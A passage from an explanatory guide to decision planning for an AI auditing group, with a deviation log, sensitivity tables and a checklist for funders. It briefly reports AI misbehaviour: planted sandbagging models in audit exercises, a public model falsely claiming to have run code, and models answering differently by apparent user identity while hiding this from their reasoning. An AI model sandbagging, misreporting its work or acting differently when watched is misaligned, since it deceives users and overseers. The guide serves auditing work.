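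| Override | Two thirds of the board must agree and publish their reasons within 30 days. |

The board approves both versions of the 2028 budget when it signs the document, so the adjudicator's ruling selects one without another vote. If the organization loses only its access, the training and the short contracts are worthwhile because they make a later switch easier.

The deviation log starts on the same day. By the end of 2027, it might contain these entries:

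| Date | Proposed change and reason | Figures already seen | Decision | Effect on the result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20 April 2027 | Replace two flawed models that never show their flaw. | None | Adjudicator approves | None expected |
| 2 December 2027 | Leave out three sandbagging models, which the director calls unrealistic. | Auditors found 5 of 12, and none of these three | Adjudicator refuses | 5 of 12 would have become 5 of 9 |

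The director may be right that the sandbagging models are unrealistic, but should have said so before the referee chose them. The board can see from the log that the complaint came after a bad result.

### How fragile the result is

Nobody has good data for the probabilities in this plan, so the staff should see what happens when they change them. Each row changes one assumption and keeps the threshold at 0.35. The middle column leaves out the news about access.

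| Assumption | Credence after two bad exercises | Credence if access goes too |
| --- | --- | --- |
| As in the plan | 0.31 | 0.26 |
| Bad exercises are 20% likely if the crux is true, not 15% | 0.38 | 0.32 |
| Bad exercises are 40% likely if the crux is false, not 50% | 0.36 | 0.31 |
| The staff start at 0.65 | 0.36 | 0.31 |
| The staff start at 0.70 | 0.41 | 0.36 |
| The flaws are very hard to find, so bad exercises are 40% likely if the crux is true and 70% if it is false | 0.46 | 0.41 |

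Changing a single guess by five percentage points can reverse the decision when only the exercises go badly. No group can estimate such probabilities that precisely. The case for switching when both triggers go off is more robust, but it still fails if the staff start at 0.70 or the referee chooses very hard flaws.

The switching cost matters just as much. If it were 2 instead of 1.2, the threshold would fall to 0.25, and even both triggers together wouldn't justify the move, so someone other than the toolmakers should check the switching cost before the exercises begin.

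A better test would probably help much more than arguing over whether 15% should be 20%. For example, the group could add models with flaws that nobody planted. Kane and colleagues gave models a small amount of training on examples of a bad behaviour and found that models already prone to it picked it up more readily. The method identified one public model's known habit of falsely claiming to have run code. Kane and colleagues haven't compared the method with others in a realistic audit, but including flaws like this one would bring the exercises closer to what the crux is about. The method requires permission to train the model, which is a good reason to put that permission on the access list.

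Auditors should also hide who they are in some of their tests. According to Krywko, the research group Transluce found that leading models answer somewhat differently depending on who the user appears to be, and that newer models' written reasoning no longer shows this. If the models can recognize the auditors, the exercise could make the auditors look better or worse than they are.

### A checklist for funders and board members

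Somebody judging a plan like this one doesn't need to know much about AI. They can learn most of what they need by asking the group these questions:

1. What result would make you stop, and do the people who would lose their projects know about it?
2. How likely is that result if you are right, and how likely if you are wrong? If the two answers are close, the group needs a different observation.
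3. What will you believe if the result doesn't appear? A group that would learn nothing from good news has probably got its sums wrong.
4. What would this trigger have done over the past two years? If it would have missed an obvious failure, ask for a new measure.
5. Who could make the result come out well without the claim being true? That person shouldn't design the test.
6. Who rules on a disputed case, who pays them, and who takes over if they resign?
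7. What happens if nobody collects the evidence? "We carry on" is the wrong answer.
8. Which budget line changes, by how much and on what day? Has the board already voted for it?
9. Does the response survive if each probability moves by five points? If it doesn't, ask for a review with a stated default, or for better evidence.
10. What had you already seen when you wrote this, and where is the log of changes?

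A group with a new plan will rarely have good answers to all ten questions. If time is short, the second and eighth are the most important to ask, because a group can answer most of the others well and still have a plan that could never change what the group does.
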